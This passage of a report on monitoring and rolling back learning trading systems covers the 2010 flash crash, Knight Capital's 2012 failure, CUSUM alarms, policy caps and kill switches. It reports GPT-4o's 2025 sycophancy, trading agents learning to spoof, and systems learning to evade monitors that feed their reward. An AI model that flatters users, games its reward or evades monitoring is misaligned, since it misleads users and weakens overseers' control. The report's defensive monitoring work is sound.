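| 2:41 to 2:44 pm | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The price falls by about 3 per cent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 pm | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses trading for five seconds. |
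| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |

The row with 27,000 contracts shows why the selling program was so dangerous. High-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which produced a lot of volume but hardly any lasting demand, and the program measured only volume. To take invented figures, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 900. If intermediaries then traded among themselves until the volume reached 50,000, the target would rise to 4,500, even though no new investors had arrived to buy the contracts.

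By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. It followed the same rule throughout, and only its input changed. Someone who saw its orders alone might have thought it had learned to sell faster as the market fell.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied the other side of these trades, using records of every E-mini transaction that day and on the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. If their programs had rapidly learned a new and harmful policy, the pattern would probably have changed. The evidence therefore fits fixed rules in an unusual market much better, though it doesn't prove that no program was learning.

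The damage spread to individual shares, where many buyers had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their values moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The causes are still disputed. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing in the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Even if his orders contributed to the fall, he had chosen the tactic himself.

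The crash also shows the kind of data a learner can encounter. The E-mini fell for about four and a half minutes before the pause. A system making ten updates a second would have made about 2,680 updates in that time. Those updates would have supplied about 23 per cent of the weight in its estimates with a step size of 0.0001, which looked safe over one minute, and nearly all of it with a step size of 0.01. Either system would have received strong evidence for selling into a fall just before the price began to rise.

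### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The other failure began with an incomplete software update at Knight Capital, a large US broker and market maker. The SEC explained the failure in its 2013 order against the firm.

In late July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new retail order program at the New York Stock Exchange. It installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so orders meant for the new code activated the old function on the eighth server.

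Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to determine when the whole order was filled. Knight had moved that counter to another part of the software in 2005 and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. When the market opened on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending smaller orders after customers' orders had been filled.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, although the final loss also depended on the prices at which it closed its positions.

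Knight had warnings before the first trade. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The messages were not designed as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that would stop the orders.

The first attempt at a repair made things worse. Knight's staff did not know which version of the code contained the fault, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This returned those servers to an earlier version, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on them as well.

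Knight's faulty function was complete before the market opened, so none of the 45 minutes was spent learning. An adaptive system that starts out trading well would need time to learn a harmful habit, and its orders would then need time to do serious damage. The Knight case is strong evidence that the damage can happen very quickly when nothing limits the orders, but it doesn't show how quickly a system can learn the habit, which is the disputed part of the claim.

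### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Well-documented cases in which a system learned the fault come from outside trading. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. It also endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. No programmer had written an instruction to flatter users, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

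The model's scores on standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

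User ratings, like profit per trade, are a reward that is easy to count, and a system can raise either by doing something its owners would reject if they saw it. OpenAI approved a model that users had rated well, and a trading firm that looked only at profit could make the same mistake.

The timing is a much weaker match. GPT-4o learned to flatter before its release, during scheduled retraining with human approval, not through online learning. Its weights did not change between conversations, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the behaviour formed within minutes. Users also noticed the flattery and complained about it, whereas traders who lose money to a spoofing program may never find out why.

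OpenAI also had a known good version to restore, because it had released the new one as a single, deliberate step. A system that updates ten times a second produces 234,000 versions in a 6.5-hour trading day. Its owner would first have to identify the last good one, and could restore it only if somebody had saved it.

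## Monitoring: how quickly a harmful change can be detected

OpenAI took about two days to see that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong. A trading firm may have only minutes or seconds, depending on how fast its system loses money. A damage budget gives a rough figure:

loss ≈ rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) + cost of closing positions

Suppose a firm's market-making system has learned to hold large, one-sided inventories and is losing $2,000 a second. The firm can bear a loss of $500,000 and expects to spend $100,000 on closing the positions. The remaining $400,000 gives it 200 seconds to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the system. If it were losing money at Knight Capital's rate of about $10 million a minute, it would have a little over two seconds.

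Factories have long budgeted for faults in a similar way. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) uses a cost model that assigns a cost to each hour a production line is faulty, until somebody has detected the fault, found its cause and removed it. In trading, the hourly cost is less steady because the position may keep growing. Under the square-root rule for market impact, doubling a position makes it about 2.8 times as expensive to close, so each extra second of delay tends to cost more than the one before.

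The budget covers only the firm's own losses. A system that has learned to spoof may be making money, so the firm also needs limits on the behaviour itself.

### Why profit is a poor alarm

Profit is the easiest signal to watch, but a minute of profit data is mostly noise when the profit per trade is small. Profit can also be slow to show harm, because a system that pushes up the price of its own holdings shows a gain until it sells. Profit may even rise when the system manipulates the market, as it did for Byrd's spoofing agent.

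A total can also stay level while the decisions behind it change. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated a model that declines suspicious payments. After a retraining, it began to treat one group of customers as riskier for no good reason. The share of legitimate payments it declined rose from 11 to 25 per cent in that group and fell to 5 per cent among everyone else. The overall decline rate stayed the same by design, and fraud losses hardly moved. Alarms on those two totals did not go off in any of the 200 batches of payments after the change.

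### Signals that show behaviour

Signals based on what the system does can reveal a bad habit before it shows up in the accounts. Each also has innocent explanations.

| Signal | Habit it could reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders cancelled | Spoofing | Prices are moving fast, so old quotes are out of date |
| Share of market volume | Runaway buying, or selling into a fall | Other traders have left the market |
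| Inventory | Betting on the direction of the price | One large order has just filled a quote |
| Marked profit minus realised profit | Pushing up the price of its own holdings | The market has risen during an ordinary trade |
| Distance from an approved policy | Any learned habit, including collusion | Useful adaptation |
| Disagreement with a frozen copy | Any learned habit that affects current orders | Useful adaptation, or near-ties between actions |

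Some of these signals work better together. A high cancellation rate is more suspicious if the system keeps cancelling bids just after it has sold. The system's share of volume can mislead on its own because other traders can inflate the total, as they did in the flash crash of 2010, so a firm should also watch the number of contracts the system trades.

To measure the distance from an approved policy, the firm can run both policies on the same recorded market situations. If they choose actions with certain probabilities, a standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

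D = Σ q × ln(q / p)

The sum runs over the possible actions, where p is an action's probability under the approved policy and q is its probability under the current one. Suppose the approved policy cancels an order 5 per cent of the time in some situation. D is 0.32 if the current policy cancels 30 per cent of the time, and 0.001 if it cancels 6 per cent of the time. D is the average evidence of a change that each decision provides, so the smaller change takes over 300 times as many decisions to detect.

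If the recordings include a market crash, the firm can find out on a calm day that its system has learned to sell into a falling market, before a real fall occurs. None of the other signals in the table gives that much warning, but the usefulness of this one depends on which recordings the firm chooses.

### A frozen copy that runs in parallel

The last signal in the table comes from a frozen copy of the approved system, which receives the same live data as the learning system but sends no orders to the exchange. A monitor compares the order the copy would have placed with the one the learning system places.

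As with the comparison of checkpoints, the learner and the copy need the same position and the same random choices. Their positions soon diverge in live trading, so the monitor has to give the copy the learner's actual position before each decision.

The copy's simulated profit is less useful. Its simulated orders do not move the price, and the prices it sees already include the learner's market impact. The copy can appear to do better than the learner only because its orders never had to be filled.

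A neural network may also choose different orders from its frozen copy quite often without any harm, because an update can change which of two nearly equal actions it ranks higher, as the churn in video games suggests. Weighting each mismatch by the difference in order size would keep trivial mismatches from hiding serious ones. Even a large mismatch doesn't show which system is wrong, since after a real change in the market the learner should trade differently from a copy frozen before it. This signal shows that learning has changed the orders, and the other signals help the firm judge whether the change is harmful.

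### The cumulative-sum test

A monitor needs a rule for deciding when a signal has moved too far. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced a widely used one in 1954, the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k), with an alarm when S passes h

Here x is the latest reading, measured in standard deviations above its normal level. The test subtracts an allowance, k, from each reading and adds the result to a running total, S, which cannot fall below zero. If k is 0.5 and S starts at 0, readings of 0.2, 1.4, 1.1 and −0.3 bring S to 0, 0.9, 1.5 and 0.7. Readings that stay slightly above k will therefore eventually trigger an alarm, but the effect of a single small excess fades as later readings fall below k.

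The best k is half the shift the firm wants to detect. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that this choice gives the shortest delay of any test with the same average time between false alarms.

Suppose one reading arrives each second, the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, and the average rises by one standard deviation. With k at 0.5, S then grows by about 0.5 a second. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay give an approximation that, with b = h + 1.166, reduces in this case to:

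average seconds to detect the shift = 2 × (e^−b + b − 1)

average seconds to a false alarm = 2 × (e^b − b − 1)

At h = 5, the test detects the shift after about 10 seconds and raises a false alarm about every 16 minutes, or 25 times in a 6.5-hour trading day. At h = 10, it takes about 20 seconds and raises a false alarm about every 39 hours, or once in six trading days. Doubling h doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer, because the time between them grows roughly exponentially with h.

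These are averages, and individual times vary widely. In SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a guide to a statistics program, one version of the test averages 370 readings between false alarms, but half of the false alarms come within 255 readings.

The same approximation shows how much detection time depends on the choice of signal. If the policy that earns 0.01 standard deviations per trade starts to lose 0.01 instead, and the firm accepts one false alarm per trading day, a test on profit needs nearly 15,000 trades to detect the change, or about 25 minutes at ten trades a second. A test could instead count how often the learner and its frozen copy disagree each second. If they make ten decisions a second and their usual disagreement rate of 4 per cent rises to 20 per cent, this test would take about five seconds with h at 10. That estimate assumes that the decisions are independent and the counts are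 close enough to normally distributed.

### Why market data weaken these figures

Readings from a market are rarely independent. *Mathematical and Algorithmic Advances in Machine Learning for Statistical Process Control* warns that standard tests on correlated, high-frequency data raise far too many false alarms, because normal patterns in the data register as faults. *The CHEWMA Chart*, which concerns the climate inside historic buildings, notes that the cumulative-sum test is especially sensitive to this problem.

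In a rough calculation where each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on, the variance of a long run's total is three times as large as for independent readings. At h = 10, the average time between false alarms then falls from 39 hours to a few minutes. Raising h to nearly 30 would restore the 39 hours, but would increase the detection time from 20 seconds to a little under a minute.

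A firm can model how a signal normally behaves and monitor the difference between each reading and the model's prediction. If cancellations always rise after a large price move, for example, the firm would count only those beyond the expected rise. The model has to stay fixed or change slowly, because one that adapts quickly could learn to predict the harmful behaviour.

Market data also contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. *Strong Gaussian approximation for U-statistics in high dimensions and beyond* (2026) points out that such values cause frequent false alarms in standard tests for a change in volatility. When SigmaXL ran the cumulative-sum test on skewed, heavy-tailed simulated data, false alarms became 2.3 times as frequent.

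*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) develops tests that tolerate outliers. A simple version caps every reading at three standard deviations, so no single reading can add more than 2.5 to S. The cap also delays the response to a real disaster, because a test that starts from zero with h = 10 then needs at least five readings to raise an alarm.

A firm that watches six signals on each of 50 shares runs 300 tests, and their false-alarm rates add up. With the threshold h at 10, the tests would together raise a false alarm about every eight minutes. Raising h to 15.7 brings the combined rate back to one in 39 hours, and detection then takes about 32 seconds. A firm can therefore use many alarms if it raises their thresholds. In a market shock, though, dozens of them may go off together even if the system has learned nothing harmful.

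Some firms may want a small chance, α, of ever having a false alarm, which is a stricter requirement than a low rate of false alarms. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that any test meeting this requirement must become slower as time passes. After t readings, the delay can reach the order of ln(t/α)/D, where D is the divergence defined above. For a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5. With α at 1 per cent and one reading a second, the formula gives a delay of about 26 seconds after an hour and 35 seconds after 20 trading days. The added delay is modest, but a firm that can tolerate an occasional false alarm can avoid it.

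### A published test on a trading policy

Aldridge and Krawciw tested a monitor on a simulated trading policy that learns to react too strongly to trading costs. The policy chooses an order size in each of 500 periods. For the first 300, it trims its orders slightly when costs are high. It then becomes six times as sensitive to costs but stays within its position limit. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that profit need not fall after such a change.

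Two versions of the monitor were compared, each using the latest 20 periods. The passive version uses only the costs and the order sizes, and measures how closely they move together. The replay version can also rerun the decision rule with different costs while holding all other inputs fixed, which removes the noise from those inputs. A frozen copy with the same data and position makes a good comparison for much the same reason.

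In the main example, the replay version raised an alarm after 7 periods and the passive one after 55. Neither gave a false alarm in the 100 periods set aside to check for them. Aldridge and Krawciw repeated the test 30 times for each setting, using different random numbers each time. The table gives the averages for a sixfold increase in sensitivity. The alarm level is in standard deviations above the monitor's normal average.

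| Alarm level | Delay with replay (periods) | Delay without replay (periods) | False-alarm rate with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 12.5 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 5.5 | 16.3 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 8.3 | 25.3 | 0.3% |

The replay version detected the change in all 810 trials, which also covered weaker and stronger changes. But a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a monitor that checks every second, because it would produce over 200 false readings in a trading day. Many would cluster because successive 20-period windows overlap, but staff would still have a lot to check.

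The payment model was harder to monitor. A more sensitive measure, which tracked how the model's errors were changing rather than their total cost, detected the change described earlier after 13 batches. When Aldridge and Krawciw made the change a third weaker, the same measure missed 17 per cent of cases at its most sensitive setting and took 65 batches on average to detect the rest. In practice, detection would also be delayed because customers take weeks to dispute payments, whereas a trading system's costs are known almost at once.

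All the data were synthetic, and every change was sudden. A period could represent a second or a day, so the results show that this kind of monitor can work, but not that it would detect harmful behaviour in a live market within seconds.

### What a person can do in the time available

Suppose a trader needs 15 seconds to notice an alarm and open the right screen, 60 seconds to judge whether the system or the market has changed, and 15 seconds to stop the system. With 20 seconds for detection, the total is 110 seconds. At $2,000 a second, the firm loses $220,000 plus the $100,000 for closing positions, which is within its budget. At $10,000 a second, the budget allows only 40 seconds, and detection takes 20 of them.

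These times assume that somebody is watching and trusts the alarm. A trader who has already dealt with 25 false alarms that day will probably be slower to act on the next one. The response can also go wrong, as Knight's first repair did.

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an AI agent takes is unlikely to be realistic, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The damage budget is one way to decide which actions can wait for a person. If detection and a realistic human response together take longer than the budget allows, the first response has to be automatic.

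Limits on order size, position and price can act fastest, because a program can check them before each order leaves the firm, without waiting for a statistical test. But they catch only orders that break a limit, so they can miss a system that spoofs with small orders.

The response to a statistical alarm can depend on its threshold. At h = 5, the monitor could switch off learning and let the system keep trading with its current policy. A false alarm would then interrupt adaptation for only a few minutes, so 25 a day may be tolerable. Detecting a change sooner matters because a system with a large step size can replace most of its earlier experience in ten seconds. At h = 10, the monitor could stop the system from adding to its positions and call a person.

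If each unnecessary stop costs $5,000 in lost profit, false alarms would cost about $125,000 a day at h = 5, compared with about $800 a day at h = 10. The lower threshold stops the market maker ten seconds sooner when it does go wrong, which saves $20,000 each time. That is worthwhile only if the market maker goes wrong at least about six times a day, and a firm should not run a system that fails that often. At Knight's rate of loss, ten seconds would cost about $1.7 million, and the lower threshold pays for itself if it catches one such failure every few weeks.

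People are still better placed to judge whether an unusual market justifies unusual orders and whether the system should restart. They also have to set the limits and thresholds, but they can do this before trading begins rather than while the system is losing $2,000 a second.

### Drift that stays below the threshold

A test tuned for a large, sudden shift is slow to detect a small one. The table shows the average time to an alarm with k = 0.5, h = 10 and one independent reading per second.

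| Shift in the signal (standard deviations) | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 seconds |
| 1 | 20 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2 minutes |
| 0.25 | 35 minutes |
| 0.1 | 6.6 hours |
| 0 (false alarm) | 39 hours |

A second test with a smaller k can run alongside the first. With k at 0.05 and h at about 65, it raises false alarms at the same rate as the first but detects a shift of 0.1 in about 19 minutes. Correlated readings would lengthen that time, as they do for larger shifts.

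Both tests can miss gradual drift if the firm keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour. Suppose a system's cancellation rate rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day, and the monitor uses the previous day's average as the baseline. It will measure a shift of only 0.1 each day, even though the rate moves by three standard deviations over 30 days. A self-adjusting threshold has a similar weakness. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes one for networks of AI agents that is set to keep the long-run rate of alarms at a chosen level. If a behaviour increases slowly enough, the threshold can rise with it.

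The remedy is to measure all later change against one fixed reference, such as the policy that people last approved. Useful adaptation will eventually trigger alarms as well. Somebody then has to examine the current policy and either approve it as the new reference or reject it. Slow drift leaves time for this review, as long as the firm doesn't approve each small step just because it is close to the last one.

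Drift below the alarm's threshold becomes more likely if the system's reward depends on the alarm. Penalising the system for setting off the alarm also rewards behaviour that the alarm misses, so the low scores from Byrd's recogniser may reflect harmful behaviour that it failed to detect. A firm can reduce this risk by keeping some monitoring signals out of both the reward and the system's inputs. The system can still learn harmful behaviour that those signals miss by chance, but its reward no longer encourages it to evade them.

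## Halting and rollback: what can be undone and what cannot

Most alarms go off only after a harmful policy has started to trade. A firm can prevent some of the harm by checking each update before it affects any orders, but these checks also delay useful updates.

### A cap on each update and each day

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method of reinforcement learning, has a cap of this kind built in. In each round of training, it stops pushing an action's probability further once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a set band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. A policy that cancels an order 5 per cent of the time in some situation should reach about 6 per cent after one round. But ten rounds, which could take a second, would bring it to 31 per cent.

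A firm therefore also needs a daily cap on how far the system can move from a fixed reference policy. If the cap is 0.05 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, the measure of distance between policies used in monitoring, the cancellation rate can rise from 5 to about 13 per cent in a day, however many updates the system makes. If each evening's policy becomes the next day's reference, the rate can reach 25 per cent on the second day and pass 30 per cent on the third. The cap therefore delays the system by three days if 30 per cent is the right response to a new market, but gives only three days' protection if the rise is the start of spoofing. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority warns firms in its guidance (PRA, 2018) against splitting a significant change into smaller ones that get less rigorous testing.

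The cap has to limit the difference between the policies at the start and end of the day, not the sum of every change in between. Schaul and colleagues calculate that a typical game-playing program changes its preferred action about a million times per situation over 10 million updates, and much of that switching produces no net change.

A cap on policy change inside the training method can also fail. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trained PPO programs on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks, and the programs ended up choosing almost at random in every situation. PPO's cap only removes the incentive for further change on the examples in the current batch, and Moalla and colleagues found that it stopped working as the network lost its ability to tell situations apart.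 A safer design compares the old and new policies on recorded market situations after each update, and discards the update if they differ too much.

Some bad habits pass even that check:

- **Changes in rare situations.** Suppose crashes make up 1 per cent of the recordings, and the chance of selling in one rises from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. This adds only 0.046 to the average divergence, which is under the cap. The firm therefore needs a separate cap for crashes.
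- **Small changes that accumulate.** If slightly different quotes raise the share of purchases among a market maker's trades from 50 to 52 per cent, 10,000 trades of 100 shares leave it holding about 40,000 extra shares. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares limits on a program's choice of actions with limits on the situations it reaches, and finds the latter consistently better at preventing a program from exploiting a flawed reward. For a market maker, that means limiting inventory as well as changes in its quotes.
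- **Rare actions with hugely overstated rewards.** Raising an action's chance from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a divergence of only 0.006. If a data error credits that action with $10 million, the average recorded reward still rises by about $10,000 per decision.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the last point. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, a policy can stay close to the original and earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful. The reward models tested in the paper, which score the output of language models, appeared to have errors with lighter tails. Extreme price moves are a reason to expect heavier tails in trading, but a firm would have to measure the errors in its own reward to find out.

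### Learning on a copy

A firm can let the approved policy trade while a copy learns from the same data and sends no orders. The copy replaces the approved policy only after it passes a set of tests. A minute of misleading data can still corrupt the copy, but the firm can discard it before it trades.

The tests cannot rely on profit if promotion has to happen within minutes. At ten trades a second, it takes more than two hours to collect the 80,000 trades per policy needed to detect a difference in profit of 0.01 standard deviations. Tests of behaviour are faster because a program can check within seconds how the copy would act in a recorded crash, or how often it would cancel orders.

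These tests work well for a habit such as selling into every dip, but less well for habits that depend on how other traders respond, because recorded traders do not react to the copy's orders. For example, a copy that has learned to keep its spread wide when a rival does may look merely cautious.

Learning from another policy's trades is also risky. Schaul and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a copy of a successful game-playing program continued to train on data from the original. The copy's performance became unstable and sometimes collapsed, probably because its training data never included the results of its own mistakes.

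The delay between promotions matters too. In the games that Schaul and colleagues studied, programs kept most of the exploration benefit of constant updating if the acting policy was no more than about 1,000 updates old. When it was up to about 7,500 updates old, performance sometimes suffered. At ten updates a second, those ages are 100 seconds and 12.5 minutes. Markets may differ, but the experiment suggests that a short delay for testing need not sacrifice much of the exploration benefit.

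### Release at small size

A version that passes its tests can start with small orders in a few stocks. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the British rules on algorithmic trading, requires firms, before deployment, to set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, positions, and the number of trading venues. A market maker that would lose $2,000 a second at full size would lose about $20 a second at a hundredth of that size.

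Staged release slows adaptation because a new version trading at small size produces less evidence of how it performs. If it trades only one of the 50 shares the firm trades, the profit test that took just over two hours would take about 17 trading days. Learning has to stay off during each stage, or the version that reaches full size will differ from the one that passed at small size.

A feedback loop through the system's own market impact can go undetected in this kind of trial. Suppose that at full size, each cent of forecast rise leads to purchases that add 1.2 cents to the price, so the forecast runs away. Under the square-root rule, orders a hundredth as large have a tenth of the impact, so the purchases add only 0.12 cents and the forecast settles. They add more than one cent only when the system reaches about 70 per cent of full size. The last increase in size may therefore be the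 most dangerous, and a firm should make it in small steps.

### Limits that the learner cannot change

The simplest protection is a separate program that sits between the learner and the exchange and rejects orders that break fixed limits. It does not slow learning, though it may block a good trade in an unusual market.

The program has to count orders that are still waiting to trade. Suppose a system has a limit of 50,000 shares and already holds 45,000. If it sends 20 bids for 1,000 shares each and the program checks only the current holding, every bid passes. If they all trade, the system ends up with 65,000 shares. Knight Capital made this mistake in some of its trading groups, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight's main risk monitor also relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when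 trading was heavy.

The British rules also require a throttle that disables a system after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Such a control might have stopped Knight's runaway orders early.

Other habits besides spoofing with small orders can fit within such limits. A market maker allowed to hold 50,000 shares may learn to hold 50,000 all day. Two market makers that keep their spreads wide may never break a limit, because their orders are small and their prices are close to the market.

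### The order of response

Once an alarm goes off, the firm should first save the system's current state and freeze learning. This takes almost no time and leaves the system's orders in the market. It also stops the system from learning from the emergency and preserves the faulty policy for investigators.

The next step is to restrict trading, usually by allowing only orders that reduce the position. Orders already at the exchange can still be filled, so the firm also has to cancel them. A kill switch stops new orders and cancels existing ones at once, but a crude one also cancels hedging orders and offers to sell that would have reduced the firm's risk. The PRA expects firms to decide beforehand what happens to outstanding orders and to test how quickly the switch works.

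A simple fallback program then takes over, frozen and with few rules, such as "sell 1,000 shares a second until the position is zero". The firm restores a checkpoint last, because a restored policy does not reduce the loss on shares the firm already holds, and restoring the wrong one can make matters worse. Knight's staff kept the firm connected to the market while they searched for the cause, and the SEC order faults the firm for not giving them clear guidance on when to disconnect.

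In this example, a market maker has learned to keep buying as the price falls. It holds 175,000 shares at the start, buys 1,000 more each second and loses one cent per share every second. As in the earlier example, the monitor reaches its lower alarm threshold after 10 seconds and its higher one after 20. The losses below exclude the spread and the price impact of selling.

| Time | What happens | Shares held | Loss so far |
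|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The harmful buying begins. | 175,000 | $0 |
| 10 s | The monitor saves the system's state and freezes learning. | 185,000 | $18,000 |
| 20 s | The monitor blocks new bids, cancels old ones and alerts a trader. | 195,000 | $37,000 |
| 21 s | The exchange confirms the cancellations, but bids for 5,000 shares have traded in the meantime. | 200,000 | $39,000 |
| 22 s | The fallback starts selling 1,000 shares a second. | 200,000 | $41,000 |
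| 95 s | The trader decides that the sale should continue. | 127,000 | $160,000 |
| 222 s | The fallback sells the last shares. | 0 | $241,000 |

More than four-fifths of the loss came after the buying stopped. A kill switch without a fallback would have left the firm holding 200,000 shares and losing $2,000 a second until somebody acted.

Automation still makes a large difference. If the firm had relied on the trader to stop the buying after 110 seconds and then sold at the same rate, it would have lost about $659,000, over its $500,000 budget.

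The fallback could also sell faster. At 4,000 shares a second, it would finish in 50 seconds and lose $50,000 instead of $200,000 to the falling price. Selling faster saves money overall if it lowers the average selling price by less than 75 cents a share. The firm could also hedge by selling futures on a share index and buying them back as the position shrinks. If 70 per cent of the fall affects the whole market, the hedge reduces the $200,000 loss to about $60,000. A hedge is less useful when the system has been moving the price of one company's shares, because the index may not follow when that price falls back.

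### What a checkpoint must contain

Once the firm has the position under control, it can repair the learner. Restoring a checkpoint that contains only the weights may not reproduce the behaviour the firm approved.

| Part | What it contains | What can go wrong if the firm does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that turn inputs into orders | The harmful policy remains |
| Optimiser state | Running averages of recent updates, which shape the next ones | Updates continue in the harmful direction |
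| Stored experience | Past observations, actions and rewards | The system learns the habit again |
| Input scaling | The averages and spreads used to standardise inputs | The restored weights misread the market |
| Configuration | Reward, step size, exploration rate, limits and code version | Old weights run under settings that do not suit them |

Input scaling is easy to overlook in a rollback. Suppose that before a crash, trading volume averaged 2,000 shares a second with a standard deviation of 1,000. The system would scale a volume of 5,000 to 3, meaning far above normal. If the scaling adapted during the crash to an average of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 4,000, the same volume would scale to 0.25. If only the weights were then restored, the system would respond to a very busy market as if it were an ordinary one.

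The optimiser has a smaller effect. At a common setting, the running average of earlier steps makes up nine-tenths of each step, and new data makes up the rest. If the rollback doesn't reset that average, it moves the weights a total of about nine full steps in the old direction. At ten updates a second, most of this movement happens within two seconds.

For a language-model agent, the firm also has to restore the agent's notes on earlier trades, because restoring only the model would not undo behaviour caused by a harmful note.

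All the parts restored in a rollback have to come from the same moment and match the rest of the firm's systems. Knight Capital's failed repair was in effect a mismatched rollback, because the older code was incompatible with the orders still arriving.

### Finding a version from before the fault

The time of the alarm is a poor estimate of when the fault began. A sudden shift may have started 20 seconds before the alarm, and a slow drift several hours before. With a cumulative-sum test, a better first estimate is the last time the running total was zero.

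The firm can then test saved versions of the policy on the same recorded situations, with learning off. Saving one every minute produces 390 versions in a 6.5-hour day. Testing the middle version shows which half of the day to search next, and repeating this finds the minute in which the behaviour changed in about nine tests. This method assumes that the behaviour persisted once it appeared. If the policy switches back and forth because two actions have nearly equal scores, the firm has to test more versions.

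The firm should restore a checkpoint from somewhat before the first visible change, because the misleading data may have started to move the estimates before any order changed. An earlier checkpoint is more likely to be clean but less suited to the current market. Keeping every version that people have approved gives the firm a fallback if all of the day's checkpoints are bad.

### How stored experience brings the habit back

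Suppose a system correctly estimated that selling into a dip loses 5 per trade, then learned during a misleading minute that it earns 20. The firm restores the old weights but keeps all the stored trades. Half of the stored trades that sold into a dip come from the bad minute, so the average reward for that action is 7.5, and replay moves the estimate from −5 towards 7.5. With a step size of 0.01, the estimate passes 5 after about 160 updates. The best alternative earns 5, so the system then prefers selling into dips again. At ten updates a second, this takes 16 seconds if every update concerns this action, and less than three minutes if only one in ten does. No new trades are needed.

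Experiments with simulated robots support the general mechanism. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) periodically erased a program's whole network but kept its stored experience. On a task it had already mastered, the program regained its earlier performance within a few thousand steps. At 32 updates per step, 3,000 steps meant 96,000 updates. A trading system could make that many updates quickly on stored data because it would not have to wait for new market data.

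Nikishin and colleagues also showed that a failed system's experience can still be useful. They gave a new program the stored experience of one that had performed badly, and the new program learned quickly. The data were good enough to learn from, but the failed program had trained too heavily on its early data. In a market, the stored data may be the problem, for example if the reward counted paper gains that the system had created by pushing up the price.

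How the firm should handle the records therefore depends on what was wrong with them. If the observations were accurate but the rewards were not, the firm can recalculate the rewards, for instance by valuing each position at the price it would have sold for. If other traders placed false orders, the firm can set those records aside. Deleting everything is a poor default, because Nikishin and colleagues found that regularly deleting all stored records badly hurt performance. A trading system would also lose what it had learned about a real crash.

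Even a clean store will soon fill with the same kind of trades if the firm turns learning back on without correcting the reward or restricting the action.

### What remains after a rollback

Restoring an earlier policy does not reverse the trades made by the harmful one. The counterparties own what they bought and have spent or reinvested what they received. Exchanges sometimes cancel trades at extreme prices, as they did after the flash crash of 2010, but a harmful system can lose a lot of money at prices that look almost normal.

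Knight's orders affected many people with no connection to the firm. In 75 stocks, its trades made up more than 20 per cent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent, according to the SEC order. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved more than 10 per cent and Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. Some other traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* reports that the firm's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days.

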